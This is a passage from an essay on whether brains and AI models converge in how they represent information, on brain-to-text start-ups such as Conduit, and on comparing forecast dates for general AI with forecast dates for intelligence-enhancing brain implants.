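Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this on a large scale with models that turn text into embeddings. Their program, vec2vec, learned from a million embeddings from each of two models, but the two sets came from different passages of text. It converts an embedding into a common format and from there into the other model's format. Training imposes four requirements:

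- A separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec must learn to fool it.
- An embedding that goes into the common format and back to its own must return nearly unchanged.
- An embedding that goes into the other model's format and back must also return nearly unchanged.
- Embeddings must keep their similarities to one another after translation.

Fooling the other network is not enough, because a program could do that and still turn every passage about cooking into a realistic embedding of a passage about tax. When the researchers dropped either of the last two requirements, the program almost never found the right match.

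With all four in place, it ranked the right match for a translated embedding first among 8,192 candidates between 82 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of text models. Jha and colleagues see this as support for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis, that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data develop arrangements so similar that a program can translate between them without paired examples. A brain and a language model have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data.

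The method was also fragile. In one test, accuracy fell from 92 to 81 percent when the method had only 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, and to 1 percent when it had 10,000. Training succeeded from 14 of 15 random starting points for two closely related models, but from only 3 of 15 for two unrelated ones. When one of the models had learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72 percent.

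### How brain data could break the match

Noise can make the wrong match fit best. If it made A and B appear 3.8 apart and B and C 3.6 apart, the best fit would swap A with C, and the distances would not reveal the mistake. A larger set gives more distances to check against one another, but brain recordings are noisy and scarce.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues aligned different people's brain responses without paired examples, but their results depended heavily on the recordings. Given a person's response to a photograph, their computer found that person's response to another viewing of it 99 percent of the time for the participant with the steadiest data and 62 percent for the participant with the least steady. Alignment between people also depended on the starting point, so the researchers generated ten candidate alignments for each pair of people and kept those that agreed best across the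 group. They do not know whether the method would work with noisier recordings or for more abstract thinking.

Collecting more data is slow. Participants in that data set needed 40 sessions in the scanner to see up to 10,000 photographs three times each. At that rate, 50,000 would take 200 sessions. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues managed with fewer photographs by allowing only rotations and reflections, but this restriction works only if the two arrangements are already nearly the same.

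Individual experience is a further obstacle. A language model may represent kitchens in general well but have no representation of the kitchen where a particular woman grew up. A program that relies on arrangement alone would match her memory to whatever occupies a similar position in the model. Jha and colleagues saw a comparable problem when they trained translators on Wikipedia text and tested them on medical records. One translator's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 1 percent, though another, between two closely related models, still scored 100 percent.

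None of these groups has translated brain activity into an AI model's format without paired examples. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used pairs to compare brains with networks, and Jassim and colleagues used them to connect brains to Llama. A cooperative user can supply pairs by looking at pictures or typing sentences. Translation without pairs would be most useful for thoughts the user can't label, such as half-formed ideas, but researchers know least about whether brains and networks arrange those thoughts alike.

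### Conduit's plan for thought-to-text

Conduit, a start-up in San Francisco, is betting that models can learn from examples to turn brain activity into text. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI to join Conduit in July 2026, describes its method in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). Conduit records brain activity from outside the skull while people do things such as write, then trains models to predict text with a similar meaning to what the person wrote.

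Conduit says it gathered about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. TecnoAndroid's *AI e dati neurali* describes two-hour sessions in which volunteers talk with a language model by voice or keyboard. The volunteers wear a helmet that combines EEG with other sensors, including one that uses infrared light to track blood oxygen.

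If 4,000 people took part, each contributed an average of two and a half hours. *LibriBrain* (Özdogan, Landau and colleagues, 2025) recorded one person for more than 50 hours. Conduit's approach therefore relies much more on people's brains being like each other than on brains being like AI, because what a model learns from one volunteer has to help it with the next.

Bashkansky reports that each tenfold increase in the hours of data raises the similarity between the predicted embeddings and the right ones by the same amount. Two more such increases would bring Conduit's 10,000 hours to a million, which would take 50 years at the pace of the first six months. Conduit could record faster with more helmets, but each further gain of the same size would still require ten times as much data, and the gains may shrink before the text becomes reliable.

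Bashkansky replies that decoding does not have to be perfect. She compares the brain signal to a noisy GPS reading, which becomes useful when combined with a map and a planned route. The language model and the context of the user's work serve as the map. In one scene she imagines, a user looks at a chart and feels confused by its labels, and the system has an AI agent relabel the chart.

In that scene, the system may be relying mostly on the map. A language model that knew which chart was open might suggest clearer labels without any brain signal. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, recommends that researchers report the neural evidence separately from the language model's contribution. Conduit could do this by giving its system brain recordings from the wrong moments and measuring how much worse the text becomes.

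Such a check matters because non-surgical brain-to-text systems have a poor record. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, wrote that earlier methods had not beaten chance on standard measures, and presented the first result that clearly did. TecnoAndroid notes that Conduit has been vague about how its models work and that the project has yet to show verifiable results. NDTV Profit's *After AI, Mind Reading Is The Next Big Thing For Silicon Valley* says it is unresolved whether a headset can be as precise as an implant.

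The later stages are only plans. Bashkansky expects AI companies to train their models to accept Conduit's representations directly, which would let users send mental images as well as words. The companies would make the formats fit, as Jassim and colleagues did on a small scale, so brains and AI would not need to converge by themselves. She also expects Conduit to work on "general write", which means sending information into the brain, and thinks success at reading from the brain will greatly reduce the data this needs.

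Learning to read brain activity would help only partly with writing information into the brain. Many patterns of activity can go with the same sentence, and a decoder learns to ignore the differences between them, so running it backwards would not reveal which pattern to produce in a given person. A helmet that records activity also cannot produce any.

### When the brain and the machine both learn

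A decoder with fixed weights leaves all the learning to the user. This can work well, as it did for the BrainGate participant who roughly tripled his typing speed with practice. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, a pair in which both sides learn can do better. In the paper's everyday example, people learn what to type into a search engine while the engine learns which results they want. Nobody supposes that the engine represents a question the way its user's brain does.

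But two learners can get in each other's way. Suppose that a cursor lands 10 centimetres to the right of its target. On the next attempt, the user corrects a share u of the error by aiming farther left, and the decoder corrects a share d by shifting its output left. If neither allows for the other's correction, then

next error = (1 − u − d) × last error

| User's share (u) | Decoder's share (d) | Error on the next four attempts (cm) |
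|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 7.0, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0, 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0 | 1.2 | −2.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | −12.0, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 |

When the user and the machine both make modest corrections, the cursor reaches the target faster than it would with the user alone. If their corrections are large, the cursor swings farther off each time, even though either learner would have succeeded alone. Both follow the same learning rule here, so giving brains and machines the same rule would not be enough to make the interface stable.

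Decoders and people also adapt at different speeds. A decoder can update within seconds, whereas a person may need days of practice to form a habit, and by then the decoder may have changed so much that the habit no longer suits it. Orange, the French telecoms company, reports on its research site that a decoder which recalibrates too quickly performs worse and hinders the user's learning. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes how a decoder trained on a beginner's poor signals can hold the beginner back, so the paper's method gives more weight to the better signals.

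The user and the decoder may also have different goals. A user may accept a slightly less accurate movement that takes less effort, while the decoder is designed only to reduce error. A team that includes Maneeshika Madduri and Amy Orsborn used game theory to model the two as players who each balance performance against effort. They tested the model on people who controlled a cursor with electrical signals from their muscles, and found that the decoder's learning rate affected both performance and how users behaved. Orsborn told the University of Washington that the design of such systems had previously been "always ad hoc".

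Researchers still can't easily tell whether the user is learning. The team estimated each user's strategy from the relation between muscle activity and the positions of the cursor and target. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that changing the decoder makes the cursor move differently, which can alter the estimate even if the user's strategy stays the same. He also proves that the estimates can be identical whether or not a user changes strategy. His objection doesn't affect the findings about the user and decoder as a pair. He suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to see how the user responds to each.

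Engineers can keep the pair stable without making the machine learn as a brain does. They can slow the decoder's adaptation, or give it a model of how its user is likely to change. In *A Multi-Agent Control Framework for Co-Adaptation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel found that a decoder which allowed for changes in the brain's signals adapted better in simulations. Knowing the brain's learning rule would improve such a model, but the decoder could still learn by a quite different rule.

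So far, mutual adaptation has worked for controlling cursors and similar devices. Bashkansky imagines a much closer connection, with an AI that feels to its user like a sixth sense or another limb. That AI would learn from the brain's responses to its own suggestions, and it would be even harder to tell whether the person was thinking better or just agreeing more often.

### What convergence could and could not supply

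Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and whose company Science is developing the PRIMA retinal chip, said in the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025) that AI and neuroscience are "drawing together". He cited the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. He believes that AI models arrive at the same representations as the brain, and takes this as a sign that AI research is on the right track.

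That goes further than the evidence for shared geometry, which is strongest for broad categories. Hodak's idea of a merger also depends on learning how two hemispheres produce one unified experience, because engineers might then add a machine as a "third hemisphere". He said this involves "some physics that we don't understand yet". Even if a network represented everything as a brain does, that question could remain open.

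Some of the best-documented similarities between brains and networks are in vision, but Hodak's own account of artificial vision shows how little they help with writing information into the brain. PRIMA stimulates cells in the retina before the eye compresses the image roughly a hundredfold on its way to the optic nerve, so engineers can simply project a picture onto the chip. Hodak said that nobody knows how to encode an image for the optic nerve, and that stimulating the visual cortex produces flashes of light but no structured vision.

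Closer convergence would still help somewhat. Engineers could use a network that matched a person's visual cortex in detail to find which pattern of activity corresponds to a staircase. They would also need electrodes that could produce that pattern in the right cells, safely and for years, and surgeons willing to implant them in a healthy person. An AI that resembled the brain would provide neither, so convergence gives little reason to expect enhancement implants any sooner.

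Even if brains and networks remain different, engineers can still build speech decoders, brain-controlled cursors and perhaps a headband for giving instructions to an AI, because all of these can learn from examples. Doubts about convergence are therefore only weak evidence for the forecast that general AI will come first. The dangers of surgery and the difficulty of writing information to the brain are much stronger reasons to expect this.

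Lasting differences would matter most for the closest kind of merger, in which an AI passes its intermediate thoughts to a person. If the AI had a concept with no counterpart in the person's brain, a translator would have no brain pattern to match it to. The person would have to learn the concept, perhaps over months, as people with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a signal that no healthy ear produces.

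## How do the forecasts for implants and general AI compare?

Most dated forecasts put general AI between 2028 and 2050. Very few people have put a date on an implant that makes healthy people much more intelligent. The two available dates, 2035 and 2045, come from a researcher at a company that builds brain interfaces and an inventor who advises another such company. These forecasts suggest that general AI would probably come first, but much depends on how each forecaster defines general AI.

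### When forecasters expect general AI

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two main questions about general AI. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version is a single system that can hold a convincing conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The strong version must pass as human with expert judges for two hours, answer hard questions in dozens of subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. Neither definition requires a system to be able to do a job, and the strong one includes a physical assembly task that few office jobs involve.

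*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more demanding definition, under which general AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' views would see a 40 percent chance of general AI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so their overall median would be after 2050.

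AI companies give earlier dates for automating AI research, a narrower goal than general AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Such a system would excel at AI research and might then speed up progress on automating other occupations. Both companies benefit if investors believe these dates.

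The early dates for general AI depend heavily on one trend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds on half of its attempts. This length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it now doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

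Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the time needed to reach longer tasks is:

months = doubling time × log2(task length / 16 hours)

A month of work (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away and a year of work (2,000 hours) is 7. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI will reach month-long tasks in spring 2027 and year-long tasks in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates are early 2028 and spring 2030. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is uncertain too.

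### Reasons to expect it later

People have long made overoptimistic forecasts about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. All three dates passed without general agreement that the forecast had come true.

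METR's headline figure also describes an AI that fails half the time, which is not good enough for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to make a ruinous mistake in every minute of a task. In that model, the task length it can complete 99 percent of the time is a fixed fraction of the length it can complete half the time:

log(0.99) / log(0.5) = 0.0145

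An AI that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Reaching 99 percent reliability on 16-hour tasks would take about six more doublings of task length, or another two years at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one. These estimates assume that the trend doesn't slow down, but Ord expects it to slow appreciably from 2027.

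Software tasks with a clear test of success may also be easier than most professional work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", on the schedule it had set a year earlier. But by its own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, extending the trend would never lead there.

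However, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. 2032 and 2050 are both reasonable dates for general AI.

### Dates for implants

In Fortune (2017), Musk said that people with no disability could be using the technology in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he also forecast how fast users would communicate through the implant, which is not a measure of how well they reason. He expected Neuralink to reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years and "maybe" a megabit per second in five. Its best users now reach about 10 bits per second, so reaching a megabit by August 2029 would require a 100,000-fold increase, with the rate doubling about every two months.

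Musk also predicted in 2024 that hundreds of millions of people would have Neuralink implants within 20 years, according to PC Gamer. Company documents described by NDTV set a target of implanting devices in 20,000 people a year by 2031. Neuralink went from 21 participants in January 2026 to just over 30 in November, a pace of about 11 a year. To reach its target, it would have to increase that pace about 4.5-fold every year for five years. Its president plans to begin implanting devices in healthy people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026).

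Kurzweil expects AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and people to begin merging with machines around 2045, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* (2026). He therefore expects general AI to come first, by about 16 years. He also claims that interfaces will expand intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045, according to Improve the News' *When Will Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Become Widely Available?* Subsense, the start-up he has joined as an adviser, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would reach the brain and respond to magnetic coils in a headset. It is still testing parts of the technology in mice and hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027.

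Bashkansky puts dates on Conduit's plans. She expects to use its headband to instruct AI agents in 2027. By 2030 she expects to have the direct link to AI models, with work under way on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 she expects writing to the brain to have made her think faster than ever, even with her AI switched off. Only the 2035 forecast involves cognitive enhancement, which Conduit would have had just five years to develop. She calls these scenes "optimistic but highly plausible". Metaculus users thought the first was unlikely to happen early. In June 2026 they gave a 2 percent chance on *Will any coding tool introduce an integration with brain-computer interface technology*, which had a deadline of November 2026.

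Forecasting platforms mostly have questions about regulatory approval. In February 2025, two groups gave very different answers:

- Users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface* (2025) gave a 6 percent chance that the FDA would approve any implanted BCI for able-bodied people by the end of 2030. The approval would have to name such people explicitly and could not limit the device to medical purposes.
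- Users of Metaculus forecast when the FDA would let Neuralink sell and implant a device "into general consumers". Their median was January 2034, with a 25 percent chance by June 2029 and a 23 percent chance of a date after 2049.

The second event is narrower, since it concerns only one company, yet the Metaculus users thought it far more likely to happen soon. Some of them may have counted approval for patients. The June 2026 list includes what seems to be the same question, titled "Date of FDA Approval for Neuralink BCIs", with a median of August 2033.

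Few people have made forecasts about wider use, and those forecasts have changed a lot. In November 2025, the 32 forecasters on exmateriae's *Will humans be able to communicate via telepathy before 2050?* (2024) put the chance at 60 percent. By June 2026, there were 37 forecasters and the estimate had fallen to 43 percent. Only five people answered another question, about when BCIs will be as common as smartphones, and their median forecast was 2066.

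Nobody appears to have surveyed neuroscientists about when an implant will make healthy people much more intelligent, so there is no counterpart to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The platforms' questions are poor substitutes because a company could win approval, sell millions of devices and let users send each other messages by thought without improving anyone's reasoning.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

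The target dates for several Neuralink forecasts have already passed. In 2017 Musk told Wait But Why that the company aimed to sell a product for certain severe brain injuries in about four years, as Entrepreneur also reported. He first aimed to begin human trials in 2020, according to Fortune (2022). In late 2022, after missing some of his earlier timelines, he expected the first human implant within six months (Fortune, 2022).

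| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: human trials begin | 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| Musk: a product for severe brain injuries | 2021 | Nothing on sale by late 2026 |
| Musk: first human implant within six months | Mid-2023 | About eight months late |
| Musk: ten people with implants | End of 2024 | Three |
| Musk: usable by people with no disability | 2025–2027 | Not yet in trials with healthy people |
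| Metaculus: first human implant | August 2024 | Seven months early |

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk presented his forecast of ten people with implants as a hope that depended on regulators. The Metaculus forecast, from Jgalt's *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device* (2022), was too pessimistic.

Musk predicted in 2017 that healthy people would use implants within eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* (2017) replied that this was "not going to happen". The ten years end in April 2027, and the magazine will almost certainly be right. Musk also said in January 2026 that Neuralink would begin high-volume production that year. By late November, it had given implants to just over 30 people in total, which does not suggest much demand for mass production.

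Neuralink did eventually put working implants in people, so Musk's record doesn't show that his goals are impossible. But his predictions for trials and medical products were off by years, and enhancement is much harder than either, so his dates are better read as best-case estimates.

### The earliest approval for paralysis

Neuralink announced the LINK trial without giving its size or completion date, as Silverman notes, so estimating an approval date requires assumptions about each stage.

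Neuralink's first feasibility study offers some guidance. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, gives an enrolment period of 2.4 years for that study and lists its main safety results at 12 months after surgery. LINK participants should expect to take part for about 24 months, and the FDA's review may take another 12 to 18. The faster enrolment and the time to prepare the application are guesses:

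| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment and surgery, from January 2027 | 12 months | 29 months |
| Follow-up after the last operation | 12 months | 24 months |
| Preparing the application | 3 months | 6 months |
| FDA review | 12 months | 18 months |
| Approval | April 2030 | June 2033 |

Even the slow schedule may require Neuralink to speed up. If 59 participants had no serious complications, the company could rule out a true complication rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Enrolling 59 people in 29 months would require two operations a month, about twice its recent pace. A smaller trial would finish sooner but provide weaker evidence of safety. Approval could also come before April 2030 if the FDA accepted a shorter follow-up, or it might never come if the device failed.

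Thomas Oxley, the head of Synchron, said in 2025 that an implantable BCI company takes "15+ years", according to Improve the News. For Neuralink, which began in 2016, that would mean 2031 or later, within the same range. On this timetable, even approval for paralysed patients would probably come after June 2029, so a 25 percent chance of approval for general consumers by then is hard to defend.

### What enhancement would still require

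An approved implant for paralysis would give surgeons experience and the company revenue. To turn it into a device that makes healthy people much more intelligent, its makers would still need:

- a method that substantially improves reasoning, learning or memory in people who already think well, which nobody has demonstrated
- electrodes that can reach the relevant cells and keep working for many years
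- permission to operate on healthy volunteers, whose possible benefit must justify the risk
- a trial that separates the device's effect from practice and expectation, and measures useful abilities over years
- approval for healthy users, or doctors willing to implant a medical device in them without it

Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink could consider augmentation once thousands of people had used the implant for years with minimal risk. At about 11 operations a year, reaching the first thousand would take roughly 90 years, so the plan depends on medical approval and a huge increase in operations. He also described a faster route. Because paralysed users are already having surgery, Neuralink intends to give them a communication rate above the normal human level, so the first people with superhuman bit rates may be patients.

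The medical timetable also gives a rough idea of how long testing takes. Neuralink operated on its first participant in January 2024, so approval between April 2030 and June 2033 would come about six to nine years later. If a healthy volunteer received an implant that enhanced thinking in 2030, the same interval would put approval between 2036 and 2039. Counting the first successful volunteer instead of approval would make the date 2030, but Neuralink's president has promised only that a healthy person will have an implant by then, not that it will enhance thinking.

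### How the order depends on both dates

Even if general AI has the earlier median date, an enhancing implant could still come first, because both dates are uncertain. A simple model assumes that each technology has a constant chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. Waiting times of this kind are called exponential. If the two are also independent, the chance that the implant arrives first is:

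P(implant first) = A / (A + I)

A is the median wait for general AI and I is the median wait for the implant. The formula works because a technology with half the other's median wait is twice as likely to arrive at any given moment, and so twice as likely to arrive first.

Counting from the end of 2026, Metaculus' forecast of 2032 for general AI is about 6 years away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 is 24 years away. There is no expert median for implants, so a wait of 30 years is only an assumption. Some informal guesses are longer. The commenter on McCaleb's post who left a neuroscience doctorate once hoped for substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years, but later thought it was more like 50 to 75 years away.

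| Median wait for the implant | General AI in 6 years | General AI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 29% | 62% |
| 30 years | 17% | 44% |
| 60 years | 9% | 29% |

Someone who expects general AI around 2032 should therefore be fairly confident that it will come first, while someone who expects it around 2050 should be much less sure. Even with a 24-year wait for general AI, the implant is more likely to come first only if its own median wait is shorter, which needs a separate argument about neuroscience and surgery.

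A constant yearly chance is unrealistic for implants. With a 30-year median, it implies a 13 percent chance that an enhancing implant arrives by the end of 2032, when the United States may not yet have approved even an implant for paralysis. Developing and testing an enhancing implant might take 12 years. If none can arrive before then and the median stays at 30 years, the chance that the implant comes before general AI falls from 17 to 6 percent if AI has a 6-year median, but only from 44 to 40 percent if AI has a 24-year median. The minimum wait matters more when AI is expected sooner, because AI is then likely to arrive before the 12 years are over.

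### How each field affects the other

The two waiting times aren't really independent. A war or a long recession could delay both technologies, and cheaper computing could speed up both. Doubling or halving both waits doesn't change the order, because A / (A + I) stays the same. The order could change only if something affected one field more than the other.

AI already helps implant research by improving decoders, and better AI may design electrodes, plan experiments and find patterns in recordings. If general AI is 6 years away and the implant would otherwise take 30, AI would have to make implant research five times as fast, starting now, for the implant to have an even chance of coming first. Today's AI is unlikely to do that, because much of the work is surgery, animal experiments and waiting to see whether a device still functions.

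Once general AI exists, it could speed up implant research far more, so the implant may follow soon afterwards. In the simple model, if the median wait for an implant were still 30 years when general AI arrived, making research ten times as fast would cut it to 3 years. Trials would limit the speedup, because more intelligent researchers can't shorten a two-year follow-up period. People might also skip implants altogether. Shulman expected advanced AI to develop digital copies of human brains quickly and thought these copies would probably be far more powerful than interfaces.

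Discoveries about the brain can also speed up AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn in a footnote to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*. If a breakthrough in understanding memory cut the median wait for the implant from 30 years to 15 without affecting AI, the implant's chance of coming first would rise from 17 to 29 percent. If AI developers used the same discovery to cut the median wait for AI from 6 years to 4, the chance would rise only to 21 percent, because both technologies would tend to arrive earlier.

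Enhanced researchers might also speed up AI, as Bostrom expected, and many would probably work on it because the field has so much money. NDTV puts total investment in the major American BCI companies at a little over $2.75 billion, and the largest technology companies now spend far more than that on AI data centres every month. But this is a remote possibility, because someone would have to build an effective enhancement before general AI arrives.

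### What a pause in AI would change

A pause would give implant makers time without requiring them to work any faster. Suppose that governments stopped progress towards general AI for d years while implant research continued as before. In the simple model, the chance that the implant comes first becomes:

P(implant first) = 1 − 2^(−d/I) × I / (A + I)

With a 30-year median for the implant, a ten-year pause in general AI development raises the chance that the implant comes first from 17 to 34 percent if general AI would otherwise have a 6-year median, and from 44 to 56 percent if it would have a 24-year median. If no enhancing implant can arrive for the first 12 years, the pause raises the chance in the 6-year case only from 6 to 20 percent, because it ends before any implant is ready. A six-month pause adds about one percentage point without the 12-year wait, and less with it.

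If general AI is 6 years away, the pause would have to last about 22 years to give the implant an even chance of coming first, in either version of the model. The former neuroscience student judged that AI would need to be delayed by about 20 years to leave enough time for research on both AI safety and human enhancement. He also thought that effort would achieve more if spent on extending the delay than on speeding up enhancement.

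The model assumes that a pause would not slow implant research, but that depends on the rules. A ban on training the most powerful AI models would hardly affect speech decoders, which are much smaller networks. A broad restriction on AI research or computer chips could slow neuroscience as well. The model also assumes that AI development resumes where it stopped. If computers kept improving and researchers kept publishing ideas during the pause, general AI might arrive soon after the pause ended. Developers who ignored the pause would shorten the delay further.

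Yudkowsky and Soares support human augmentation but say it is no substitute for halting AI research. The smarter people they hope for would not need implants, but other forms of enhancement might take just as long. Shulman pointed out that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, because the children would first have to grow up.
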